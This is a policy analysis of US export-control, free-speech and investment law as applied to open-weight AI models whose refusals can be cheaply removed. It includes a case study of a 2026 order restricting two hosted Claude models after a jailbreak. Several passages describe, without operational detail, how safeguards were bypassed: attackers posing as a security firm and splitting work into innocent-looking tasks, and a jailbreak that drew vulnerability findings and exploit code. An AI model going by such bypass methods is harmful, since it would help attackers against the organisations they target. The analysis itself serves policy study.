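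Unlocking GLM-5.2 would probably make a bigger difference in biology than in technical hacking work, because it refused sensitive biology questions more often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, though far less often than the American ones. CAISI describes its results as a lower bound on misuse because it relied on prompts alone and did not test any model with its refusals removed. It also measured how often GLM-5.2 answered the biology questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were right.

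How easily a model can be unlocked matters most when the model refuses consistently, because unlocking then makes a large difference to what the user gets. For example, gpt-oss consistently refused OpenAI's questions about biological weapons.

### Misuse so far

The clearest documented harm from altered open-weight models involves image generators. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. In 2024, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues had likewise found a considerable marginal risk for fake sexual images. But these findings provide little evidence about the marginal risk of chatbots, and image generators are usually far smaller than the language models that most export-control proposals target.

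The record is thinner for language models. Casper and colleagues cite research that found versions of open-weight models fine-tuned for malicious tasks. This is evidence of demand, and perhaps of intent, but it doesn't show how many crimes the models made possible or whether the criminals could have used something else. The millions of downloads of unlocked models don't show this either, since many downloaders may be curious, or annoyed by refusals of harmless requests.

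Some of the best-documented cases of misuse involve hosted models that nobody had unlocked. OpenAI has published several reports on people who used its services for phishing and other attacks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. The hackers told Claude that they worked for a security firm and split the attack into small tasks that looked innocent, so they didn't need to change the model's weights.

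Cases like this support the view that determined attackers can manage without unlocked models. But such cases are easier to discover, because the company that hosts the model can examine the hackers' conversations. If the same group had used a downloaded model, investigators might have traced the break-ins without learning that the hackers had used AI.

The shortage of documented cases is weaker evidence of safety for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because it is harder to track how people use open-weight models. Casper and colleagues point out that this difficulty also makes it harder to study the risks and weigh them against the benefits. A government that waits for proof from real crimes before acting may wait a long time, even if the harm is already happening.

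## How does export control law treat model weights?

American export controls don't cover published model weights, because they exclude published information in general. Once a developer has posted a model for anyone to download, nobody needs an export licence to send it abroad, however capable it is and however easily people can remove its safety training. The exclusion was not written with AI in mind. In January 2025 the government issued a rule specifically about model weights, but the rule kept the exclusion and was never enforced.

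### From classification to licence

An exporter must first determine whether an item is subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The EAR cover most American goods, software and technology. They also cover some foreign products that contain enough American content or whose makers used certain American technology or equipment (WilmerHale, *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI*, 2025).

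If the item is subject to the EAR, the exporter classifies it using the Commerce Control List, which describes sensitive items and gives each entry a code. In the code 4E091, for example, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. An item subject to the EAR that matches no entry is called "EAR99". An exporter who is unsure of the classification can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security for a ruling.

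The classification determines which destinations require a licence. The customer or the intended use can also make a licence necessary, even for an EAR99 item, for instance if the buyer is on the Entity List or runs a missile programme. If a licence is required, the exporter looks for an exception and applies for a licence if there isn't one.

If an American company keeps a model's weights private and a German firm wants a copy for its own servers, the company would have to identify which export control entry covers the weights, check whether that entry requires a licence for Germany, and check the firm and its planned use of the weights. The company would have to do much the same before giving the weights to a German engineer visiting its office in California, because the law treats that as an export to Germany, known as a "deemed export".

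None of this applies to an item outside the EAR, and publication can put an item there. *§ 734.7 Published*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), defines unclassified technology or software as published once the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example through libraries, open conferences or public websites. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software projects, tells developers that this puts most open-source technology outside the EAR.

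Weights that a developer posts on a public site under a permissive licence count as "published", so they fall outside the EAR regardless of what the model can do or what it would cost to unlock. The same goes for weights that someone downloads, strips of refusals and reposts. If that person instead sold the unlocked copy privately to a foreign customer, it would not be published, and the EAR could apply. But without an entry for weights on the control list, the copy would probably be classified as EAR99, which most foreign customers can receive without a licence.

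Under this definition, a cautious developer that sends weights only to vetted laboratories, and forbids them to pass the files on, has not published the weights and remains subject to the EAR. Awkwardly, it would not be subject to the EAR if it posted the same weights for everyone. Many "open" models come with custom licences that limit who may use them or how, so WilmerHale warns that whether an open-weight model counts as published depends on the terms of its licence.

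### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued its main rule on the spread of AI a week before leaving office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, mostly concerned the chips used to train models. It also created 4E091, the first export category for model weights.

The category covered the weights of closed models (those with unpublished weights) trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, including any used in later fine-tuning. According to WilmerHale, the Bureau did not believe that any existing model met the criteria, but expected the most advanced models to do so soon. By the standard estimate, training Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens of text took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, a little over a third of the threshold.

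Exporters would have needed a licence to send these weights anywhere in the world, except to companies with headquarters in the United States or 18 favoured places, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan. Under strict security conditions, those companies could also have stored the weights in most other countries, but not in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. For most other recipients, the Bureau would have started from a presumption of denial. The rule also covered weights trained abroad if the developer used advanced chips subject to the EAR.

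Export classification 4E091 did not cover published weights. It also did not cover closed models trained with fewer operations than the largest published model, even if their training exceeded 10²⁶ operations, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025). The Bureau reasoned that nobody would have a reason to steal a closed model if a more powerful one was free.

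A private model built on a published one was also exempt, unless its developer had added a lot of training. Law firms disagree about the limit. WilmerHale puts it at 10²⁵ operations or 10 percent of the training operations, whichever is higher. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* puts it at 2.5 × 10²⁵ or 25 percent.

Suppose the largest published model had taken 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. The rule would have treated these invented models as follows:

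| Model | Covered by 4E091? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The published model itself | No | Its weights are public |
| Closed model, 3 × 10²⁶ operations | No | It used less compute than the published model |
| Closed model, 8 × 10²⁶ operations | Yes | It used more than both the threshold and the published model |
| Private version of the published model, 10²⁴ operations added | No | The extra training is only 0.2 percent |
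| Private version of the published model, 3 × 10²⁶ operations added | Yes | The extra training is 60 percent |

With 10²⁶ operations added, or 20 percent, a private version would be covered on WilmerHale's account and exempt on ArentFox Schiff's.

The disagreement makes no difference to unlocking, because removing the refusals from Llama 3 70B took at most about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. Even the lower limit of 10²⁵ would have allowed someone to do it more than five million times. The limits were suited to catching a company that built a much stronger private model from a published one.

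However, removing a closed model's safety training would not have exempted it from the rule. The rule's text, reproduced in the *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* entry of AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, extended the control on foreign-made weights to fine-tuned or compressed versions.

Closed and published weights were treated very differently. A company storing controlled weights abroad would have needed a data centre with no windows in its server areas, and either round-the-clock guards or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. It would also have had to keep the weights on machines that held no other organisation's data. Yet under a clause at the end of the data-centre conditions, none of them prevented a developer from intentionally publishing weights.

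### Why the rule left open models out

The Bureau judged that the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish weights without a licence outweighed the risks at the time. It cited the NTIA's 2024 report, which had found too little evidence to justify restrictions, and said that excluding open weights was its general practice. It also had to follow the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR. The Act calls for controlling core technologies that could seriously threaten national security and for protecting American technological leadership.

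Critics called the exclusion a loophole, and the Bureau's own account of the danger gave them some support. In the rule's opening pages, the Bureau warned that AI could help people without expert knowledge make chemical or biological weapons. Yet the rule controlled the better-protected models and left out the ones such people could most easily misuse.

The exclusion for published weights makes more sense as part of a policy to keep American technology from rival states. Most of the rule is about theft and diversion, and the Bureau noted that stolen weights can be sent anywhere in the world instantly. A licence requirement can help keep weights secret, but not after they have been published. The open models of January 2025 were also below the compute threshold, so removing the exclusion would have changed little that month.

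But the exclusion had no upper limit. If a developer had published a model trained with 10²⁷ operations, that model would have been exempt, and so would every closed model trained with less compute. One company could therefore have removed most of the control by publishing a model. The Bureau could have responded with a new rule, but not in time to stop that release.

Other critics objected to licensing weights at all. A developer unsure whether a model needs a licence may decide not to share it, and one that employs foreign researchers might need permission before its own staff could work on the weights. The Diffusion Rule reduced the staffing problem by exempting permanent employees of companies based in the United States and the favoured countries. It also warned cloud companies that they could be liable for helping customers who trained controlled models and exported them illegally. WilmerHale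 expected cloud companies to check their customers more strictly as a result.

Some of these burdens could also have affected developers of open models. A developer preparing an open release holds unpublished weights for months and may need to share them with partners abroad during that time. It is hard to say how much this would have discouraged developers, because the rule never operated.

### Rescission and the AI Action Plan

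Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier the Bureau, by then under the Trump administration, announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* records. The Bureau argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies, and promised a replacement.

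In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which set out to encourage open-weight models. The plan presented them as useful to start-ups, researchers, and businesses and governments with data too sensitive to send to an outside company. It also argued that American open models could become global standards, which would give them strategic value. It left the choice between open and closed release to the developer, and called for better access to computing power for start-ups and academics. It also called for tighter enforcement of export controls on chips, so the administration did not oppose export controls in general.

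In 2026 the technology news site Tech Brew reported on a voluntary White House framework for testing models' hacking abilities before release. According to insiders, it would also leave out open-weight models, covering only the most advanced closed ones. The White House did not explain why. Tech Brew suggested that a safety review of an open model would achieve little, since anyone could remove the safeguards afterwards. But the government could test a copy with the safeguards already removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

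### What a control on publication would require

The government would have to change the published-information exclusion before it could require a licence for posting weights. It has changed the exclusion for other technologies, and the exclusion still has two exceptions.

Encryption software scrambles data to keep it private. Once published, it stays subject to the EAR unless its source code (the form programmers write and read) is also public and meets certain conditions. Most encryption software that people encounter is exempt. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption items not subject to the EAR* gives free apps posted online as an example.

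The other exception is a closer analogy for AI. It covers computer files for making certain guns, or their frames or receivers, when someone posts the files online in a form ready for a 3D printer or similar machine. These files remain subject to the EAR even though anyone can download them. The exception does not cover a written description of how a gun works, because the government limited it to files that a machine can use to make the weapon.

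A similar paragraph could keep certain model weights under the EAR after publication. The Bureau would also need a category like 4E091 to define which weights are covered, and a policy for granting or refusing licences. The category's definition would be the natural place for any criterion based on how easily a model's safety training can be removed.

The Bureau could probably do all this by regulation. It added the exception for gun files in 2020 without a new statute, and Congress has exempted the Bureau's export rules from most of the usual requirements for public comment. But a rule that stopped companies from publishing some of their main products would invite a lawsuit, and the government would have a stronger defence if Congress had clearly authorised the rule.

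The ENFORCE Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in May 2024, would have given the Commerce Department explicit power to control exports of AI systems that threaten national security, and to require licences for Americans who help foreigners develop them. Like President Biden's 2023 executive order, the bill's interim definition covered models regardless of their developers' safeguards, but it did not single out models whose safeguards were easy to remove.

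The bill would have let the department require licences for open-weight releases, but would not itself have imposed that requirement. Its supporters expected it to remove legal obstacles to controlling open models. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by a large majority, but Congress did not pass it before the session ended in January 2025.

### Are model weights speech?

Even under a clear statute, requiring a licence to publish model weights might violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, rules that require official permission to publish. But it is unclear whether they would treat a weights file as speech, according to *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026).

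The nearest precedents come from the 1990s, when the US government treated strong encryption much like a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to share it. Export rules required a licence, so Bernstein sued. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled in Bernstein's favour, finding that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to one another, and that the licensing system gave officials too much discretion and didn't adequately protect applicants.

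That ruling is of limited use to AI developers. The panel ruled only on source code and did not decide about object code, the form that computers run. The full court then agreed to rehear the case, which cancelled the panel's decision, and the government relaxed its encryption rules before the full court ruled.

Other courts gave mixed answers. In 1996 a federal judge upheld the government's refusal to let Philip Karn, an engineer, export a disk of encryption code, although the government allowed exports of a book containing the same code. In 2000 another appeals court agreed with Bernstein that source code is protected speech. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. In 2001 a third appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order banning a magazine from posting it, because the ban was aimed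 at what the program did.

One writer in Lawfare, an online journal of law and national security, argues that weights deserve less protection than Snuffle because people use source code to explain ideas to each other, while weights work only as instructions for a machine. Nobody can read Kimi K3's weights to follow an argument. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that a limit on transmitting dangerous weights concerns what the weights do rather than what they express, and that courts have repeatedly upheld such limits even on source code.

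In another Lawfare article, the writer takes the other side, arguing that language models are models of expressive activity and should themselves count as "pure speech". The government would then have to satisfy strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in American free-speech law, which requires a compelling reason and the least restrictive effective means. The writer concedes that the point is contestable and that lawmakers could still regulate AI systems.

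*AI + 1A* (Bartholdi, 2026) relies on two more established rights. Americans have a right to receive information from any source, which would matter most if the government tried to stop them from downloading Chinese models. Publishers have a right to editorial control, which the Supreme Court recently applied to social media companies in *Moody v. NetChoice*. Bartholdi argues that AI developers exercise the same right when they choose training data and design guardrails.

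The argument that weights are only machine instructions seems stronger for the file itself, but it is incomplete because researchers study weights to learn how a model works, and sharing them lets others check and extend the results. But protecting a chatbot's answers does not automatically protect every means of producing them. People who could not download a model might still be able to read its answers through a hosted service.

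A court could follow the DVD case without deciding whether weights are pure speech. It could accept that publishing weights has some expressive value and apply the less demanding test for laws aimed at function. The government would still have to prove that the harm is real, not conjectural, and that the restriction would directly reduce it without burdening much more speech than necessary. These requirements closely match the disputed premises about marginal risk and whether controls would work.

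Under that test, a government would have struggled to block gpt-oss in August 2025, because other open models were about as capable in biology once testers got past their refusals. It would have a better case against a model clearly more dangerous than anything already public, but evidence that the model's safety training could be cheaply removed would not be enough on its own.

A rule's wording could also matter. If Bartholdi is right about guardrails, a law requiring a model to refuse certain subjects would interfere with the developer's editorial choices. A law based on whether a model can plan a cyberattack once its safety training is removed would be easier to defend as a limit on function.

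Vagle argues that the government should build First Amendment protections into any system for licensing weights, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. The Supreme Court described the usual protections in Freedman v. Maryland (1965), a film censorship case. Officials must decide quickly, go to court promptly if they want to stop publication, and carry the burden of proof. Other cases require clear standards, so that officials cannot refuse a licence because they dislike the speaker.

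Under the ordinary export licensing system, the exporter has to apply and wait. Congress has exempted most licensing decisions from the usual court review, although people can still bring constitutional claims. The Bernstein panel objected to similar weaknesses in the encryption rules. A licensing system for weights would be more likely to survive a legal challenge if it had a fixed deadline, published criteria and prompt court review. However, a short deadline may not leave enough time to test a powerful model properly.

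### The law in December 2026

The promised replacement for the Diffusion Rule took a year and a half and is mainly about computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026 and formally rescinded the regulations implementing the Diffusion Rule, the source of 4E091. The new rule requires licences for advanced chips bound for overseas data centres that will supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American companies.

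These controls may make it harder for a Chinese developer to train its next model, but they do not stop anyone from publishing or downloading a model. The Bureau's summary of the new rule includes no change to the published-information exclusion. An American company can therefore still post a model's weights without an export licence, even if someone could remove the model's refusals within minutes.

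Unpublished weights remain subject to the ordinary rules on destinations, users and uses. The government can also require a licence for particular models, as it did for two hosted Claude models in June 2026. Khawam notes that this requirement applied to foreign persons inside the United States as well as abroad. The Diffusion Rule, by contrast, had placed no new restrictions on access to hosted models.

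## What happened when the US put two Claude models under export control?

In June 2026 the US government used export law to restrict two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after learning that researchers had got past one model's safeguards. This is so far the closest thing to the controls that some people want for models whose safety training is easy to remove. But both models were hosted, and the reported bypass was a jailbreak, which did not change the weights.

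### Eighteen days

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Fable, the public version, has safety classifiers that block most hacking-related requests. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company said the government had helped test Fable and approved its release.

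The government then learned of a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to either model. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, quotes the demand for an "individually-validated license" until further notice. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both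 models off for everyone.

Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to models it was testing. The European Union had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos and lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos to a list of approved American organisations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time and kept the controls on Fable. Mythos came back first although it has fewer safeguards. Its main protection is the choice of who may use it, which the government now controlled, whereas Fable depends on classifiers that had just failed a test.

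The department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned to the public the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called this a fragile truce. Mythos remained limited to selected organisations while Anthropic and the government discussed adding more.

### The government's concern

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. The letter gave no evidence for this and did not explain what those services would do with them.

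The fear is easy to understand, though. Anthropic describes Mythos as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and nearly all human experts. Anyone who got past all of Fable's safeguards would have much the same capability. Three days after release, the government already knew of one gap in them, which Amazon had found and reported. A foreign intelligence service would keep quiet about any gap it found and go on looking for more.

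Officials also objected to the way Anthropic responded. According to David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, the administration asked Anthropic to repair the fault or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Sacks said the bypass made a cyber weapon usable. A senior White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us" (Bracy, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*).

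### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic responded the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. It said that the government had given it only verbal evidence and that the bypass was narrow, unlocking one kind of behaviour rather than hacking in general. Before the release, testers inside and outside the company had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak, which would unblock a wide range of dangerous tasks.

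Anthropic then checked whether other models could do what Fable had done in Amazon's report. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that many weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. It also reports that every model tested, even the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. If so, the material in Amazon's report added almost no risk.

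Outside specialists mostly took Anthropic's side. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a security researcher who reviewed the findings and thought Amazon's team had asked the questions ordinary defenders ask. About 80 security executives and experts wrote to Lutnick that the models were good, but not uniquely so, at finding flaws. They added that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind, so the order had taken the best tools away from defenders while attackers were catching up.

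Anthropic's comparison, however, shows only that other models could have produced the particular results in Amazon's report. It does not rule out that the same technique, used on other software, could have led Fable to something harder. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no ability specific to Mythos, but it was judging its own product with a good deal of money at stake. Its statement on 12 June also mentioned only minor flaws, and it first mentioned the exploit code on 30 June. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) provides some independent support for the strength of Fable's safeguards, reporting that they held in a test where two other developers' models failed for under $300 each.

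Anthropic also said it suspects that no developer can build a hosted model that resists every jailbreak, and it warned that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases. That suspicion is hard to dispute, because people keep finding new jailbreaks for leading models. A rule that treated any bypass as grounds for control would apply to every company in the industry. This argument does not address the complaint that Anthropic was slow to repair this particular bypass, and the two sides give conflicting accounts of that.

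Politics makes the episode harder to interpret. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk. The Defense Secretary publicly celebrated the export order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, and some observers suspected it was singling Anthropic out. But OpenAI also faced pressure in the same month, and limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to trusted partners at the government's request.

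### The repair

During the shutdown, Anthropic trained a new safety classifier on the behaviour Amazon had reported. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99 percent of attempts, and that when an attempt does get through, the answer may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The government's testers at CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong.

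The 99 percent figure applies to one known technique, so it gives little idea of how Fable would do against a new one. The repair's new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

Anthropic had already set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. For example, Anthropic considers it low-risk to find flaws that any other model can find, and finding them helps the people who have to fix them. The classifiers still block much of this work, as a safety margin around more dangerous work such as building exploits. A minor jailbreak gets a user into that margin, and Anthropic believes Amazon's jailbreak went no further. With a wide margin, a classifier can fail in a small way without giving an attacker much. But an outsider who sees only that the model did something it was supposed to refuse can't tell whether the failure was small or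 large.

### Rating a jailbreak

The dispute over how serious the bypass was led Anthropic to propose a common scale. It worked with partners that included Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and Anthropic published an early draft once Fable was back. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, for information only, to CJS-4, critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on four scores:

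| Score | What makes it high |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes an attacker far beyond the tools already available |
| Breadth | The same technique works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning it into an attack takes little effort or skill with AI models |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find |

Assessors add the four scores to get a provisional level. They may raise it, for example if the fault will take a long time to repair, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they stop and rate the jailbreak CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

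The draft illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell just before then, when no other tool could, would have rated as severe. The same jailbreak would rate zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw. The ratings therefore measure marginal risk, though under another name, and publishing a strong open-weight model would lower them in the same way.

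If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon finding that led the government to restrict two models would presumably rate CJS-0 as well. Companies that sell models have an interest in low scores, so it matters who does the scoring. Gleave complains in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers dispute the severity of what outside testers report and decide alone when to fix it. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own rating system in November 2026, modelled on the one security teams use for software flaws. That system may produce more consistent scores, but the industry would still write the scale.

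### The "is informed" letter

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The letter takes effect at once, without the public comment period that a new rule usually requires. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese customers. It had never used one to keep a product from every foreigner.

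The letter cited two legal provisions. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the department set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that this was the first time the department had used that power. The second, section 744.22 of the EAR, lets the department require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

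Neither fits well. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the military intelligence concern a factual basis. But section 744.22 concerns a short list of countries, and the order applied equally to a Canadian programmer and a Chinese officer. The department also couldn't rely on its control list, because the only entry for AI models came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which the government had abandoned.

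### Is answering a prompt an export?

Suppose a programmer in Toronto asks Fable to correct some code. The model runs on Anthropic's servers, and the programmer gets back the corrected code but never receives the weights or any of Anthropic's own software. To require a licence for this, the government has to treat the answer, or the use of the model, as an export of the model.

The department's past practice counts against that. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, still on its website, it said that letting a foreigner use software over the internet is not an export if no software or technology is transferred. For foreigners inside the United States, the EAR require a "release" of technology or source code for there to be an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the department said in 2016 that merely having potential access to technology is not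 a release.

Congress also seems to have thought that the law didn't cover remote use. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. The bill would be largely unnecessary if the department already had that power.

The government's best answer may be that access does give away some of the underlying technology, because a foreign laboratory can train its own model on Fable's outputs. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of this practice, known as distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, but the rules on releases inside the United States still exclude that version. If the possibility of slow, imperfect copying does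 not make running a program a release of its source code, it is hard to see why it should make using a model a release of its underlying technology.

Rozenshtein also suggests treating some of the model's answers as the controlled technology. The EAR define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, so working instructions for a controlled hacking tool might qualify. This avoids the argument about access, since Anthropic plainly sends the model's answers to users. But it would justify controls only on dangerous answers, and Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves, including their help with harmless tasks such as spreadsheets and poetry. To justify that broader restriction, the government would have to show that Anthropic's classifiers could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest.

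Both analyses treat a transfer of the weights as a much clearer case, because whoever has the weights has the technology itself. The order's legal basis is therefore firmest for Anthropic's foreign employees who work with the weights, including some the company would need to repair its safeguards. This is also a problem for anyone worried about unlocking, because export law fits weights best but excludes them once they are published.

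### The lawsuit and the hearing

On 23 June one of Anthropic's customers, Legion LegalTech, sued the government in federal court in Washington, DC. Legion is an American company that makes software for lawyers, and some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion told the court the shutdown threatened its existence and the department had exceeded its powers, and that it asked a judge to cancel the order. Legion also argued that the model and its answers were informational materials, which Congress has protected from some trade restrictions.

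Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), one of its lawyers says the suit was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process." The case ended before a court answered that question, so the department can still claim the power to license access to a hosted model, and the next company to receive such a letter will have no ruling to rely on.

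On 18 June, four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick in a letter that Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked for the evidence behind the order and whether other models had the same capability, including open-weight models that remained in public use. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency consultation and public notice process that, on their reading, the 2018 Act requires before the government controls an emerging technology.

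Jeffrey Kessler, the under-secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, testified at a House hearing in July that no other agency reviewed the order and that none had to (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Kessler said that "is informed" letters do not necessarily go through the same process.

If the order rested on section 744.22, consultation may have been unnecessary, but that section is about military intelligence in particular countries. The power over emerging technology could support a wider order, but the lawmakers' procedural question applied to it. The department seems to have wanted the wider scope of the emerging technology power with the speed of section 744.22.

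Kessler would not say whether Amazon's chief executive had raised the problem with the White House, as The Wall Street Journal had reported. Kessler said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked who had made that evaluation, Kessler pointed to CAISI. The department has not published an assessment from before 12 June that readers could compare with Anthropic's tests.

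Discussing the voluntary pre-release review in President Trump's June executive order, Kessler also told the hearing that companies now know the Bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models." After the Fable episode, a company might reasonably hesitate to decline the review.

### If Anthropic had published the weights

If Anthropic had posted Fable's weights for download on 9 June and Amazon's report had reached the government three days later, nobody would have needed Amazon's technique. A copy without the classifiers and trained refusals would have been close to Mythos, with no restrictions on who could use it.

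If the model had been one that people had already downloaded, the government's concern about foreign intelligence services would have been far better founded than it was for Fable. But a letter to Anthropic on 12 June would have achieved very little, because neither a shutdown nor a new classifier would have affected the downloaded copies.

If the government was wrong about Fable, its mistake left users without the model for 18 days and lost some businesses a good deal of money before it reversed the order. It could also correct a wrong decision to delay an open release, because the developer could post the weights later, but it could not undo a wrong decision to allow one. This is a reason to examine a powerful open-weight model before its release, with its safeguards removed, rather than wait for somebody to report a bypass.

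It is not a reason to copy the June order. The government acted on a safeguard failure that, on the public evidence, gave attackers nothing they didn't already have, and it published no standard that other developers could try to meet. A safeguard failure in an open-weight model would be even less informative, because testers have got past the safeguards of nearly every model they have tried. Officials would have to establish what the model could do without its safeguards that other available models could not. The House members asked Lutnick the same question about Fable.

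The June order also did not test whether a licence can keep a model away from the people a government fears. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones, so for two weeks nobody outside the company had either model. The arrangement of 26 June did separate users, by giving only named organisations access to Mythos through servers that Anthropic controls. A developer cannot restrict access this way once it has posted a model's weights for anyone to download.

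## Do investment restrictions reach models that can be unlocked?

American investment law reaches some companies that publish easily unlocked models because, unlike export law, it has no exclusion for published information. The outbound investment rule, which bans some American investments in Chinese AI developers and requires notice of others, covers models trained with large amounts of computing power, regardless of their safeguards. A company can also count as an AI developer under the rule if it removes the safeguards from someone else's model. But the rule restricts investors, so it can't stop anyone from publishing, downloading or unlocking a model.

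### How the rule works

In August 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14105, which declared a national emergency over foreign efforts to develop technology for military, intelligence, surveillance and hacking purposes. The order named China, along with Hong Kong and Macau, as the only country of concern and covered semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. The Treasury consulted the public on an outline that month and on a full draft in June 2024. Its final rule took effect on 2 January 2025.

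The government was concerned about more than the money American investors provide. US Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), which contains the final rule and the reasons for it, argues that these investors also bring prestige, management help, and contacts with skilled staff and other investors. A Chinese start-up that could raise the same sum at home might still grow faster with backing from a well-known Californian fund.

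If such a fund wants to buy a stake in a Chinese AI company, it has to work out for itself whether the rule bans the deal, requires notice of it or does neither. Under the US Treasury's proposed version of the rule (2024), officials would not review deals case by case or issue licences, although an investor could ask for an exemption in the national interest. If the deal only requires notice, the fund can complete it and report it within 30 days afterwards. If the fund breaks the rule, the Treasury can seek penalties or make it sell the stake.

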